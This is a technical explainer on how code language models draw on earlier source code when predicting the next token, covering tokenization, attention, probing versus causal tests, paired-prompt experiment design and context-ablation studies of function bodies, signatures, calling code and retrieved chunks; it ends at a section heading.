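# How code language models use earlier source code to predict the next token

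## What a code model sees when it predicts the next token

A code language model is a neural network that predicts source code one small piece at a time. Editor autocomplete and coding agents that write whole files both use these models in the same basic way. The network takes in the text so far and gives every possible next piece a probability. Much of that text probably does not affect the result. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, try to find out which earlier code a prediction depends on and how that code affects it. Most of what they know in detail comes from open models with up to about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are much smaller than the strongest commercial systems.

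Take this short Python file, whose last line is unfinished:

```python
def count_words(text):
    """Return the number of words in text."""
    return len(text.split())

seen = set()
for line in open("notes.txt"):
    if line not in seen and count_words(line)
```

The first line is the function's signature, which gives its name, parameters and any parameter types. The docstring below it describes the function to human readers and doesn't affect what the function returns. The `return` statement is the function body, the part that Python executes on each call. Next, `seen` starts as an empty set, a collection without duplicates. The last line checks that a line of text is new and then calls the function, so it is a call site. A programmer would very likely continue with ` > 3:` and put `seen.add(line)` on the next line.

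Any stretch of this file whose influence someone wants to test, such as the signature or the assignment to `seen`, is a span.

### Tokens and logits

Before the network runs, a tokenizer cuts the file into tokens. Its vocabulary consists of character sequences that are common in a large body of text, regardless of Python's grammar. So `count_words` will probably become `count` and `_words`, and a bracket may share a token with the colon after it. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, give the example of `.factorial`, which splits into `.factor` and `ial`. With a space after the dot, which Python ignores, the pieces become `.` and ` factorial`. Li and colleagues made harmless changes like this one to spacing and naming style in the input of nine code models. The best performer, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, changed its prediction in 6.09% of the cases where the tokens changed, and in up to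 60% under one rule. Anyone who edits a span to test its influence therefore risks measuring the effect of new token boundaries instead.

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the token's logit. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results. That sum cancels out in a comparison of two candidates *a* and *b* with logits *z*:

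```
P(a) / P(b) = e^( z(a) − z(b) )
```

If ` >` scores 3 points above ` in`, it is about 20 times as probable, whatever the rest of the vocabulary scores. These two tokens are useful to compare in the example file because ` >` is natural after a call that returns a number, while ` in` would be more natural after a call that returned a word, since the next step would usually be to look the word up in a collection. Here ` >` is the target token, the one whose prediction needs explaining, and ` in` is its rival.

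The tokenizer makes the colon a worse rival to ` >` than ` in` is, even though a colon could come next if the function returned true or false. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that with the tokenizer of Qwen 3, about 68% of the places in Python code where a punctuation mark ends fall inside a longer token, such as `):`. A lone `)` therefore hardly ever precedes a separate colon in the training data, so a prompt that stops after the bracket is itself evidence against one. When Xu and colleagues asked models merely to repeat a text from the prompt, stopping the prompt in the middle of a token cut accuracy by 60% to 95%. Both ` >` and ` in` begin with a space, where most tokenizers start a new token anyway, so the end of the prompt does not bias the comparison between them in this way.

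### Completion with and without a suffix

In the simplest kind of completion, the model receives only the prefix, which is the code before the cursor. Often there is also code after the cursor, called the suffix. If the programmer had finished the file and then deleted the ` >`, the suffix would begin with ` 3:`, which alone would make a comparison sign much more likely than ` in`.

A model that works strictly from left to right can use a suffix only if it is moved ahead of the text to be predicted. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) describes a way to do this. With a fixed probability (one half in most of its runs), the training procedure cuts a document at random into prefix, middle and suffix, puts a special marker token in front of each piece, and joins them in the order prefix, suffix, middle. The model still learns by ordinary next-token prediction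 on all three pieces. At completion time, the editor sends the prefix and suffix in the same layout and ends the prompt with the marker for the middle. The model then generates until it produces an end-of-text token, which signals that the middle has joined up with the suffix. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), who work on completion models at the editor company JetBrains, mention two typical uses: writing a function body between an existing signature and return statement, and filling in missing arguments in a call.

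Another layout puts the suffix first, and *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) presents both layouts side by side. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that suffix-first order did slightly better in training. It tentatively suggests that this is because attention favours certain positions, and suffix-first order puts the two most useful places, the start of the suffix and the end of the prefix, at opposite ends of the input.

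The order of the prefix and suffix affects what an investigator has to explain. When the prefix comes first, the entire suffix lies between the unfinished line and the prediction, and the last token before the prediction is a marker that contains no code. When the suffix comes first, at most one marker separates the unfinished line from the prediction.

### How earlier code reaches the prediction

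Nearly all current code models are transformers. In a transformer, every token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. That result stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, which is why *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel.

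A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It compares the vector at that position with many learned patterns and, for each pattern that matches, adds a learned vector to the stream. The other part consists of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions.

A head computes three short vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values in proportion to those weights, converted into a form that fits the residual stream. In symbols, after Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

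```
a(i,j)  = softmax over j ≤ i of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]
head(i) = sum over j ≤ i of [ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O ]
```

Here *x(j)* is the residual stream at position *j* that the head takes as input, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The query *q(i)* is *x(i)* times a matrix W_Q, the key *k(j)* is *x(j)* times a matrix W_K, and the value is *x(j)* times a matrix W_V. (The formula leaves out a step that rescales the vectors first.) W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head attends to, while W_V and W_O determine what information it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two functions are completely separable.

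The sum over *j* is the only place in the network where the vector at one position enters the computation at another. Each embedding depends on one token, and a feed-forward layer processes each vector separately. The final step computes the logits by multiplying only the last position's vector by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can at best learn how often one token follows another. On the example file, such a model would predict the next token from the closing bracket alone.

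A token's role often can't be determined from that token alone. A quotation mark, for example, may open or close a string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined a single weight that helps a small Python model close strings, and looked for a rule to describe when the weight matters. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 on the paper's interpretability scale, while a rule that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored +0.83.

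Because the sum stops at *i*, information cannot move from later tokens to earlier ones. The vectors at the signature of `count_words` cannot contain anything about the call further down, and in a prefix-first prompt the vectors of the prefix contain nothing from the suffix. Information can take several steps to move forward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small Python models with almost all weights at zero. One model had to choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable name, and only the variable's initialisation showed which was correct. One head copied the variable's name to the position of `set()`. A second head, in a later layer, used the name to find that position and copied the type to the end of the prompt. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed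 it, also depend on the output of an earlier head.

Every component adds to the stream, so the final logits are also a sum, apart from that rescaling. Each head and feed-forward layer at the last position contributes its own amount to the score of ` >`, and several may change the score in the same direction. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) observed this with closing brackets in seven models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Many heads and neurons promoted bracket tokens independently of one another, some reliably but most not.

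### In the prompt, decodable, relied on

"The model uses the function body" can mean that the body is in the prompt, that a researcher can recover its content from the model's internal states, or that the prediction relies on it. Reliance is causal, meaning that changing the body, or the model's internal record of it, changes the prediction. Neither of the two weaker claims implies reliance, though people often argue as if they did.

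A model can fail to use information that is in its prompt. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that assign one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with long filler after each, and then ask for KEY1. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 right. When the prompt restated the correct assignment close to the question, the model got 399 right.

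Researchers test the middle claim by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal state. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word in trials with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on its final layer still identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded the answer but failed to use it. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has any causal role.

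A probe that succeeds where the model fails does not by itself show where the computation went wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model's final state equals the answer. The logit for 0 is always 0, and the logit for 1 is the answer minus 2. The logit for 1 is therefore −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model outputs 0 every time. A probe of the final state is right on every error the model makes, but the logit for 1 also reveals the answer, so that information was not lost before the output. They also tested Pythia-1.4B, comparing a classifier that read the final state with one that read only the logits of the candidate answers. On 193 errors the model made at the end of its training, they detected no advantage for the state. The conclusion of Karim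 and colleagues still holds under their definition of "used", which is "decided which token won".

A probe can also decode information many layers before the model can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs with one-digit results. They found the first layer where a probe could decode the answer. They also copied the state at each layer into a prompt without the code (a form of activation patching) to test whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. On average, the first layer where both tests succeeded came 10.7 layers after the probe's first success, or about 38% of the model's depth.

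Image models, at least, can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from states that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping certain states changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a code model does not use a span of code.

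### One token, several sufficient reasons

Almost everything in the example file points to ` >` as the next token. The name `count_words`, which appears in the signature and again at the call site, suggests a number. The docstring mentions a number, and the body returns `len(...)`, which is a number. A model might need very little of this, because comparisons are common after a function call inside an `if`, and it could rely mostly on that pattern from training. A model that worked out what the body returns would complete the line the same way as one that relied on the word "count", so the correct completion doesn't show which method a model used.

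Code models can follow common usage even when earlier code explicitly changes it. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) placed swaps of built-in functions, such as `len, print = print, len`, before 1,000 Python functions from GitHub. It compared the probability of each function's original body, which the swap made wrong, with that of a body that respected the swap. Every model in this comparison, including those from the GPT-3, CodeGen, OPT and FLAN-T5 families, gave the wrong body a higher probability, and in the OPT and GPT-3 families this bias tended to grow with model size. Newer models show a similar tendency. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked eleven frontier models for the final state of small C-like programs under rules given in the prompt. Accuracy reached 90% with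 the ordinary rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules gave familiar operators new meanings, such as using plus for minus, and the programs became more complex.

Names also help the model. *When Names Disappear* (2025) removes meaningful identifiers from programs without changing their behaviour, to measure how much of a model's apparent understanding depends on the names alone.

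Changing the function body in the example file to `return text.split()[0]`, while keeping the name and docstring, would help separate these possibilities. The function then returns the first word of the text, so the body favours ` in` while everything else still favours ` >`. If the gap between the two logits shrinks or reverses, the prediction relies on the body to that extent. Deleting the body would be a poorer test, because when the name and the body are each sufficient, removing either one can leave ` >` well ahead even though the model uses both.

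## Setting up a test: the span, the target token and the paired prompts

Changing the body of `count_words` and comparing the scores of ` >` and ` in` is nearly a complete test. For the result to be informative, a researcher must first decide exactly which token to score, which text to change, and which other explanation the result should rule out.

### Target, span and rival explanation

Earlier code, rather than grammar alone, should determine the target token. After `count_words(line`, a closing bracket is nearly certain whatever the function returns, so editing the function body could not change that prediction much. After the bracket, several tokens are grammatical, and the function's return value should decide between them. The model must also give the target, ` >`, substantial probability on the original file, because otherwise there is no prediction to explain.

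The span should be as small as the question allows. "The function" is too broad, because it includes the name and docstring as well as the body. Here the span is the `return` statement.

The rival explanations are the function's name, its docstring and the common pattern of a comparison after a call. All three stay in place when only the `return` statement changes, so if ` >` remains well ahead, they may have outweighed the body. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can use the body at all would name the function `process` in both prompts and remove both docstrings. It is easy to run one of these tests and draw a conclusion that only the other can support.

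Sometimes researchers need to change the prompt to rule out another explanation for the model's prediction. Researchers studying how a four-layer model repeats parameter names in Python docstrings realised that it could find the next name by counting lines or by eliminating names it had already used. They added parameters to the signature so that neither method gave the right answer, and the model still chose correctly more often than chance.

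### Ways to change the span

Every edit disturbs something besides the information it is meant to change:

| Edit | In the example file | Token positions | Syntax | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the `return` line | All later tokens move up | Valid only because the docstring remains | Looks like an unfinished function |
| Rename | `count_words` becomes `first_word` | May shift | Valid if every occurrence changes | Depends on the new name |
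| Random words | Random tokens replace the `return` line | Can stay the same | Broken | Very low |
| Edit one token | `len` becomes `max` | Same if each is one token | Valid | High |

Deleting the line is not neutral, because it changes the return value from a number to `None`, which Python returns when a function contains only a docstring. It also moves the signature closer to the call.

Renaming tests the influence of a name, and it usually changes the text in several places. In the example, one of those places is the call site, right before the prediction. Renaming can also change the number of tokens. In one example from Li and colleagues, changing `input_clipboard` to `inputClipboard` turns three tokens into two.

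Any word can serve as a parameter name, so the docstring researchers could fill their signatures with random words and still have valid Python. Replacing a statement with random words, however, produces text that hardly ever occurs in training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs of this kind of damage in GPT-2 small, using a more drastic edit. Their prompts resembled "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the answer to the end of the prompt, and on ordinary prompts they gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the correct answer became "John", and the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they instead added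 random noise to the second name's embedding, the heads split their attention between the two names, 26% and 21%. They suspect that noise breaks the mechanism under study, and they recommend swapping in similar tokens wherever possible.

A one-token edit does that in the example file. `max(text.split())` returns the word that comes last in alphabetical order, so the edited body favours ` in`:

```python
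return len(text.split())   # original prompt: a number
return max(text.split())   # edited prompt: a word
```

The comments are not part of the prompts. The two versions of the file are paired prompts because they differ only in the span and have different target tokens.

But such a small edit can only reveal what depends on the difference between `len` and `max`. It can't show how the model knows that an operator comes next, because an operator comes next in both prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre tests how the model handles the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian tests how it handles the language.

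Which word you change can matter just as much. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", their search missed most of the three heads that write the answer. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method they tried found all three.

The model may treat two words differently even if a programmer considers them interchangeable. The docstring researchers got confusing results when they replaced `param` with `arg`, because they had not realised that the model treats `param` specially. An early attention head behaved differently on that word, and the model also treated `self` very differently from ordinary variable names. In the example, repeating the test with `min`, which also returns a word, would show whether the effect is specific to `max`.

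### Why the token counts must match

Information in the model only moves forward, so the vectors before the edit are identical in both prompts. If the edit keeps the token count, every position after it holds the same token in both prompts, and any difference between the vectors there comes from the edit. If the edit adds a token, every later token shifts by one position, and the effect of the shift mixes with that of the new code.

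Equal token counts matter even more for activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. Copying the state at position 40, for example, makes sense only if that position holds the same piece of code in both prompts.

Averaging over many different programs raises a similar problem. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that researchers can average results position by position only if all examples have the same number of tokens and each position means the same thing in every example. Real code rarely meets these conditions. Researchers can instead match tokens by role, such as "the function's name in the signature" or "the last token before the prediction". For the prompts about John and Mary, earlier researchers picked out five such roles by hand.

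Whether the token counts match depends on the model's own tokenizer, so an edit that works for one model may fail for another. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, a study of names and comments that contradict the code, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of short Python functions whose edits take equal numbers of tokens in all four models they tested. They kept a pair only if at least one model answered the consistent version correctly and followed the misleading cue in the other. This selection ensures an effect to study, but it makes error rates on these functions a poor guide to those on ordinary code.

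Such pairs take a lot of work to write. In their paper on *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding circuits, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say this work is the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

### Scoring two named tokens

Free completions are hard to compare because a model can finish a line correctly in many ways. Comparing two candidate tokens chosen in advance gives one number per prompt and cancels out anything that affects both candidates equally, such as a general tendency to write an operator after a closing bracket. Gao and colleagues designed all their Python tasks this way.

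Two measures are useful here. The log-probability loss is the fall in the target's log-probability after the edit. The logit difference compares the target with its rival within a single prompt:

```
loss in bits     = log2 P(target, original) − log2 P(target, edited)
logit difference = z(target) − z(rival) = ln [ P(target) / P(rival) ]
```

Suppose that ` >` has a probability of 0.80 in the original prompt and 0.20 in the edited one. The loss is log2(0.80 / 0.20) = log2 4 = 2 bits, where each bit stands for one halving of the probability. The table shows two possible results of this edit, with invented numbers throughout:

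| Prompt | P(` >`) | P(` in`) | Loss | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.05 | – | 2.77 |
| Edited, first possible result | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 bits | −0.69 |
| Edited, second possible result | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 bits | 1.39 |

In the first result, the model now gives ` in` a higher probability than ` >`, as it should if it relies on the body. In the second, the probability of ` >` has fallen but the probability of ` in` has not risen, and most of the probability has gone to other tokens. The logit difference is useful here because it distinguishes the two results, while the loss is the same for both.

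Plain probabilities are harder to interpret. A fall from 0.04 to 0.01 is also a loss of 2 bits, though it is only 3 percentage points. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

When the model is very confident, an edit can substantially change the logits but barely change the target's log-probability. If ` >` and ` in` were the only candidates and the logit difference fell from 8 to 5, the log-probability of ` >` would fall by less than 0.01 bits. Counting how often the target comes first can miss the effect altogether, because ` >` would still be the top choice.

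The logit difference can mislead too. An edit that disrupts the model's computation tends to make all its scores more alike, which moves the difference towards zero. A fall from 2.77 to about 0 could therefore be the result of general disruption. A clearly negative value, together with a rise in the probability of ` in`, is much harder to explain that way. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the candidates separately as well as together, and computing several measures. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

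### Control edits

Even a loss of 2 bits doesn't prove that the model relies on what `count_words` returns. It might react to the word `max` anywhere in the file, or to any change. A control edit has the same length as the real one but should not affect the answer.

One way to build a control is to add a function that the program never calls to every version of the file:

```python
def size(items):
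    return len(items)
```

The control prompt changes `len` to `max` here and leaves `count_words` alone. If this edit causes a loss of 1.5 bits, most of the original 2-bit loss probably had nothing to do with the return value of `count_words`. If it causes a loss of 0.1 bits, about 1.9 bits remain to be explained by the body. This subtraction is approximate, since the effects of two edits need not add up. The extra function should sit close to `count_words`, because distance from the prediction alone might reduce an edit's effect.

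A second kind of control rewrites the span without changing its meaning, and here the prediction should stay the same. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) used this control along with one for length. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to write a function from its signature, a description and some code that calls it. The benchmarks, CallerEval and CoderEval, run tests on the finished function:

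| Calling code in the prompt | CallerEval | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.92% | 16.83% |
| Real calling code | 22.81% | 23.65% |
| Same code, reworded | 21.79% | 22.61% |
| Irrelevant code of similar length | 11.86% | 17.74% |
| Only the call statement | 17.90% | 17.04% |

Rewording the calling code made little difference, so the model did not depend much on its exact names and layout. Irrelevant code gave no comparable benefit, so a longer prompt can't explain the gain either. In the last row, the call statement alone seems to help very slightly on CoderEval compared with no calling code, but irrelevant code did at least as well, so the small gain may not come from what the call statement contains.

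### Counterfactual tests on whole programs

The same logic works without access to a model's scores. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) edited programs, had models complete the original and edited versions, and ran unit tests on the results. They required each edited program to still solve its task and look like real code. They also required each edit to change as few other properties of the program as possible, accepting that no edit can change exactly one.

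They applied five edits to reference solutions from three programming benchmarks:

- negating an `if` condition and exchanging its two branches
- swapping two statements that don't depend on each other
- renaming a variable from its second assignment onwards
- replacing variable names with random five-character strings
- shuffling the existing names among the variables

They then cut the original and edited programs at the same place. For the `if` edit, they cut right after the condition. One original program checked whether a number was already in a dictionary, so the model had to increase that number's count. The edited program checked whether the number was absent, so the model had to create a new entry. A model that wrote the usual code regardless of the condition would fail.

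For each program, the effect of an edit is:

```
effect = | pass(edited) − pass(original) |
```

Here *pass* is 1 if the completion passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Hooda and colleagues averaged the effect over the programs for which the model passed at least one version. The absolute value prevents gains on some programs from cancelling out losses on others.

On the two easier benchmarks, the `if` edit changed the outcome in 21% of cases for StarCoder and 6% for GPT-4. On the harder one, CodeContests, the figures were 31% and 15%. Swapping independent statements had the smallest effect overall, changing the outcome in about 7% of cases for StarCoder and under 2% for GPT-4 on the easier benchmarks. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

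Hooda and colleagues concluded that the models lacked understanding of control flow and data flow, but their analysis of StarCoder suggests that familiarity also affected the results. Changing `>` to `<=` in the `if` edit lowered correctness by 16.92%, while the reverse change lowered it by only 1.48%. Both changes require the same reasoning about branches, but `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=` in the training data they examined. Either memorised solutions or a general weakness with rarer operators could produce this pattern.

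Unit tests also pass or fail a completion as a whole, so they can't show which token went wrong first or which earlier code led to it. Paired prompts with two named tokens are therefore a better starting point for studying the model's internals.

### Checklist

- Confirm that the model predicts the target on the original prompt, and that both candidates are single tokens.
- Write down the rival explanation, and what result it predicts, before running the test.
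- Run both versions of the code to check what they return.
- Tokenize both prompts with each model's own tokenizer, and check that they differ only inside the span.
- Record the log-probability of each candidate as well as the logit difference.
- Include one control edit of equal length that should not matter, and one rewrite that keeps the meaning.
- Repeat the test with other replacement words and other programs.
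- Report how many pairs were discarded, and why.

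## Removing or changing source text: function bodies, signatures, prefixes and distant definitions

Anyone who can prompt a model, even a commercial one, can remove or replace a span of code and compare the completions. Most of the experiments below were meant to improve autocomplete rather than explain how models work internally. They scored whole completions instead of two named tokens and averaged over hundreds or thousands of tasks, so their results show which kinds of code matter in which tasks but reveal little about any single prediction.

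### Function bodies and signatures from other files

Code in one file usually calls functions from other files, and an editor can put those files in the prompt too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Context Pruning*, tested how much of that code six open models needed. They used 2,655 unfinished Python lines from CrossCodeEval, a benchmark whose tasks require information from elsewhere in the project. They first removed everything outside functions and classes from the other files, and then the function bodies as well. The table gives the share of completions that matched the original code exactly, for the largest model in each of the three families:

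| Code from other files | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | StarCoder2 7B | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.14% | 22.98% | 30.58% |
| Complete files | 33.94% | 31.45% | 36.69% |
| Functions and classes only | 36.20% | 34.43% | 39.55% |
| The same without function bodies | 34.73% | 31.26% | 38.31% |
| Bodies restored in directly imported files | 36.87% | 32.62% | 39.17% |
| Five most similar functions also restored | 39.74% | 35.76% | 42.44% |

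Removing the function bodies lowered these models' accuracy by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, so they were still about as accurate as with complete files. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most function bodies in other files hardly matter and that the signatures are enough.

Truncation confounds this comparison, however. The full prompts ran to over 50,000 tokens, but the experiment allowed at most 16,352 (8,160 for CodeGemma) and removed the start of longer prompts. The prompts with complete files therefore often lacked much of the project. Removing the bodies made room for signatures that had been cut, so the table shows the combined effect of losing bodies and gaining signatures. Separating the two effects would require keeping the same functions in both prompts.

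The last row of the table also limits the conclusion, because restoring five function bodies from the rest of the project raised accuracy by about 3 points. Restoring ten added less than 1 point more. Zhang and colleagues chose the five by using embeddings from a separate model to compare each function with the lines around the cursor. A few bodies in a project are therefore useful for predicting a given line, though most may well be useless.

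For the smallest model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the main problem seems to have been prompt length. It got 16.72% right with no other files and only 6.18% with complete files. Removing the function bodies, which also shortened the prompt, raised its score to 9.83%, so this gain is little evidence that the bodies were misleading.

Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, avoided the truncation problem by dropping any task where one of their main contexts exceeded 8,000 tokens. They worked with Pharo, a language descended from Smalltalk that has only about 2,000 public repositories on GitHub, so models have seen little of it in training. Each of their 2,185 tasks hid 3 to 10 tokens in a method that a developer had changed. They scored the completions with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a completion shares with the original code,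 so a near miss earns partial credit. The two Qwen2.5 models in this table had extra training on Pharo:

| Added to the unfinished method | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.45 | 60.05 | 52.52 |
| Signatures from the same class | 50.59 | 63.90 | 57.37 |
| Signatures from the same package | 50.21 | 66.30 | 61.12 |
| Random methods in full | 55.45 | 65.66 | 62.70 |
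| Methods from the same commit in full | 65.90 | 75.96 | 69.36 |

A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, so its methods are likely to be related. The control is an equal number of random methods. In the two larger models, these did about as well as the package's signatures, so some of the benefit of a function body comes simply from seeing more of the project's code. The related methods scored 7 to 10 points higher than the random ones.

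Some models benefited from signatures, but package signatures lowered the score of Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter completion model from JetBrains, from 56.99 to 43.01, even after training on Pharo. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 70.98 with no context to 83.02 with the related methods. On both of the study's metrics, its published scores for the other three contexts match one another or the no-context score to two decimal places. That looks like a copying error, so I would not rely on those scores.

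The experiment does not show why the related methods help. Developers often make the same edit in several methods, so the missing tokens may appear word for word in another method from the same commit. Kier and colleagues did not test the related methods' signatures without their bodies, so the gain could come from choosing the right methods, from showing them in full, or from both.

Signatures had a similarly modest effect in Java. In *Deep Learning-based Code Completion*, Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2025) trained a separate T5 model (an older type of transformer) for each kind of context. The models had to fill in up to two missing statements. With only the unfinished method, 30.58% of the completions were correct. Adding signatures from the same class raised this to 31.33%, while adding signatures of methods that call the unfinished method or are called by it raised it to 32.46%.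 Adding both sets of signatures and the most similar method from the training data raised it to 33.88%.

These small average changes combine gains and losses on individual tasks. Of the tasks solved by the basic model, the model with call-related signatures, or both, only the model with signatures solved 13.59%, and only the basic model solved 8.29%. Some of this is probably random variation between two training runs, but the signatures may still have mattered in more than 2% of the tasks, even though the average gain was 2 points.

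### The code around a call

When the missing text is the function body itself, the code that calls the function becomes the evidence. The experiment with calling code in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* showed that the call statement alone gives much less than the full calling code. Its other variants help to locate the difference. These are the results on CallerEval:

| Calling code in the prompt | Functions that pass their tests |
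|---|---|
| None | 13.92% |
| Signature of the calling function | 13.99% |
| Call statement | 17.90% |
| Call statement and uses of its result | 19.13% |
| Call statement and surrounding control flow | 21.56% |
| Full calling code | 22.81% |

The calling function's signature added almost no useful information. The uses of the result (including assignments, conditions and later calls that receive it) and the control flow around the call (`if` statements, loops and exception handlers) each added some beyond the call statement itself.

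One example in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* shows how such code can help. A function named `split_fd` had a description according to which it splits a file descriptor into a read end and a write end. (A file descriptor is a number that identifies an open file or connection.) The calling code contained this line:

```python
fd, fileobj = self.split_fd(fd)
```

It then used `fd` as a key for registering the connection. The model trained on calling code wrote the correct function, which returns the descriptor's number together with the original object. A comparison model followed the description and wrote a function that tried to unpack its argument into two ends.

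The figure for control flow is less certain than it looks, because the researchers put the full calling code in the prompt whenever they found no relevant control structure. This happened in 59.83% of instances on the second benchmark, CoderEval. The control-flow variant therefore partly measures the effect of the full calling code, and its lead over the variant that shows uses of the result may come from that code rather than from the control structures. In addition, 66 of CoderEval's 230 functions had no caller in the available code, so the researchers made up a call based on the signature and surrounding code. Such a call can add little new information.

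The benefit also depends on the model. Adding the full calling code on CallerEval raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score from 24.55% to 32.55%, but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct's from 9.13% to 6.16%. A version of the smaller model trained on calling code gained almost 9 points from the same information, so the training seems to have enabled it to benefit.

### Scoring retrieved code one piece at a time

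Instead of whole files, many completion tools retrieve short pieces of code, called chunks, that resemble the code near the cursor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, measured what each chunk contributes. For this they needed the code that the programmer actually wrote, here called *Y*. They computed the log-likelihood *L* of *Y*, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, first without the chunk *c* and then with it:

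```
L(Y | context) = sum over t of log P( y(t) | context, y(1) … y(t−1) )

score(c) = [ L(Y | file, c) − L(Y | file) ] / | L(Y | file) |
```

Here *file* is the code in the unfinished file. (The published formula lacks the absolute value in the denominator. Without the absolute value, helpful chunks would get negative scores because log-likelihoods are negative.) A chunk counts as positive if its score is above 10%, negative if it is below −5%, and neutral otherwise.

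Suppose that *L* is −10 without a chunk and −8 with it. The score is 2/10, or 20%, so the chunk is labelled positive. The chunk makes the true completion *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely. If *L* instead rises from −0.10 to −0.08, the score is again 20%, but the probability of the completion rises only from about 0.90 to 0.92. Because the score is relative, a chunk can be labelled positive whether it makes the completion several times as likely or only slightly more likely.

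Li and colleagues applied this to StarCoderBase-3B on RepoEval-API, a benchmark of lines that call a project's own functions, with ten retrieved chunks per task. Only 15% of the chunks were positive, while 5.6% were negative and the remaining 79% or so were neutral. The negative chunks affected 19.81% of the tasks. About half the tasks had no positive chunk, and most of the others had only one or two.

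They then removed chunks by label and measured exact matches:

| Chunks in the prompt | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All ten | 47.27% |
| All except neutral ones | 47.02% |
| All except negative ones | 49.96% |
| Positive ones only | 49.47% |

Removing the neutral chunks, nearly four fifths of the retrieved code, changed accuracy by a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that the labels are meaningful, at least on average.

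A chunk labeled neutral may still contain useful information, because Li and colleagues scored each chunk alone against the unfinished file. If the file already contains the same information, the chunk adds nothing and gets a neutral score. Two chunks that are useful only together, such as a function and the class it returns, could both get neutral scores. If two chunks contain the same useful definition, both get positive scores even though one would be enough.

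An editor can't compute these scores, because it doesn't have the true completion. Li and colleagues therefore labelled over 400,000 chunks in this way and used them to build CodeFilter, which trains models to predict each chunk's label before completing the code. The trained models discarded more than 80% of the retrieved text and got about 3% more exact matches on average than ordinary retrieval.

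### Trimming the prefix and suffix

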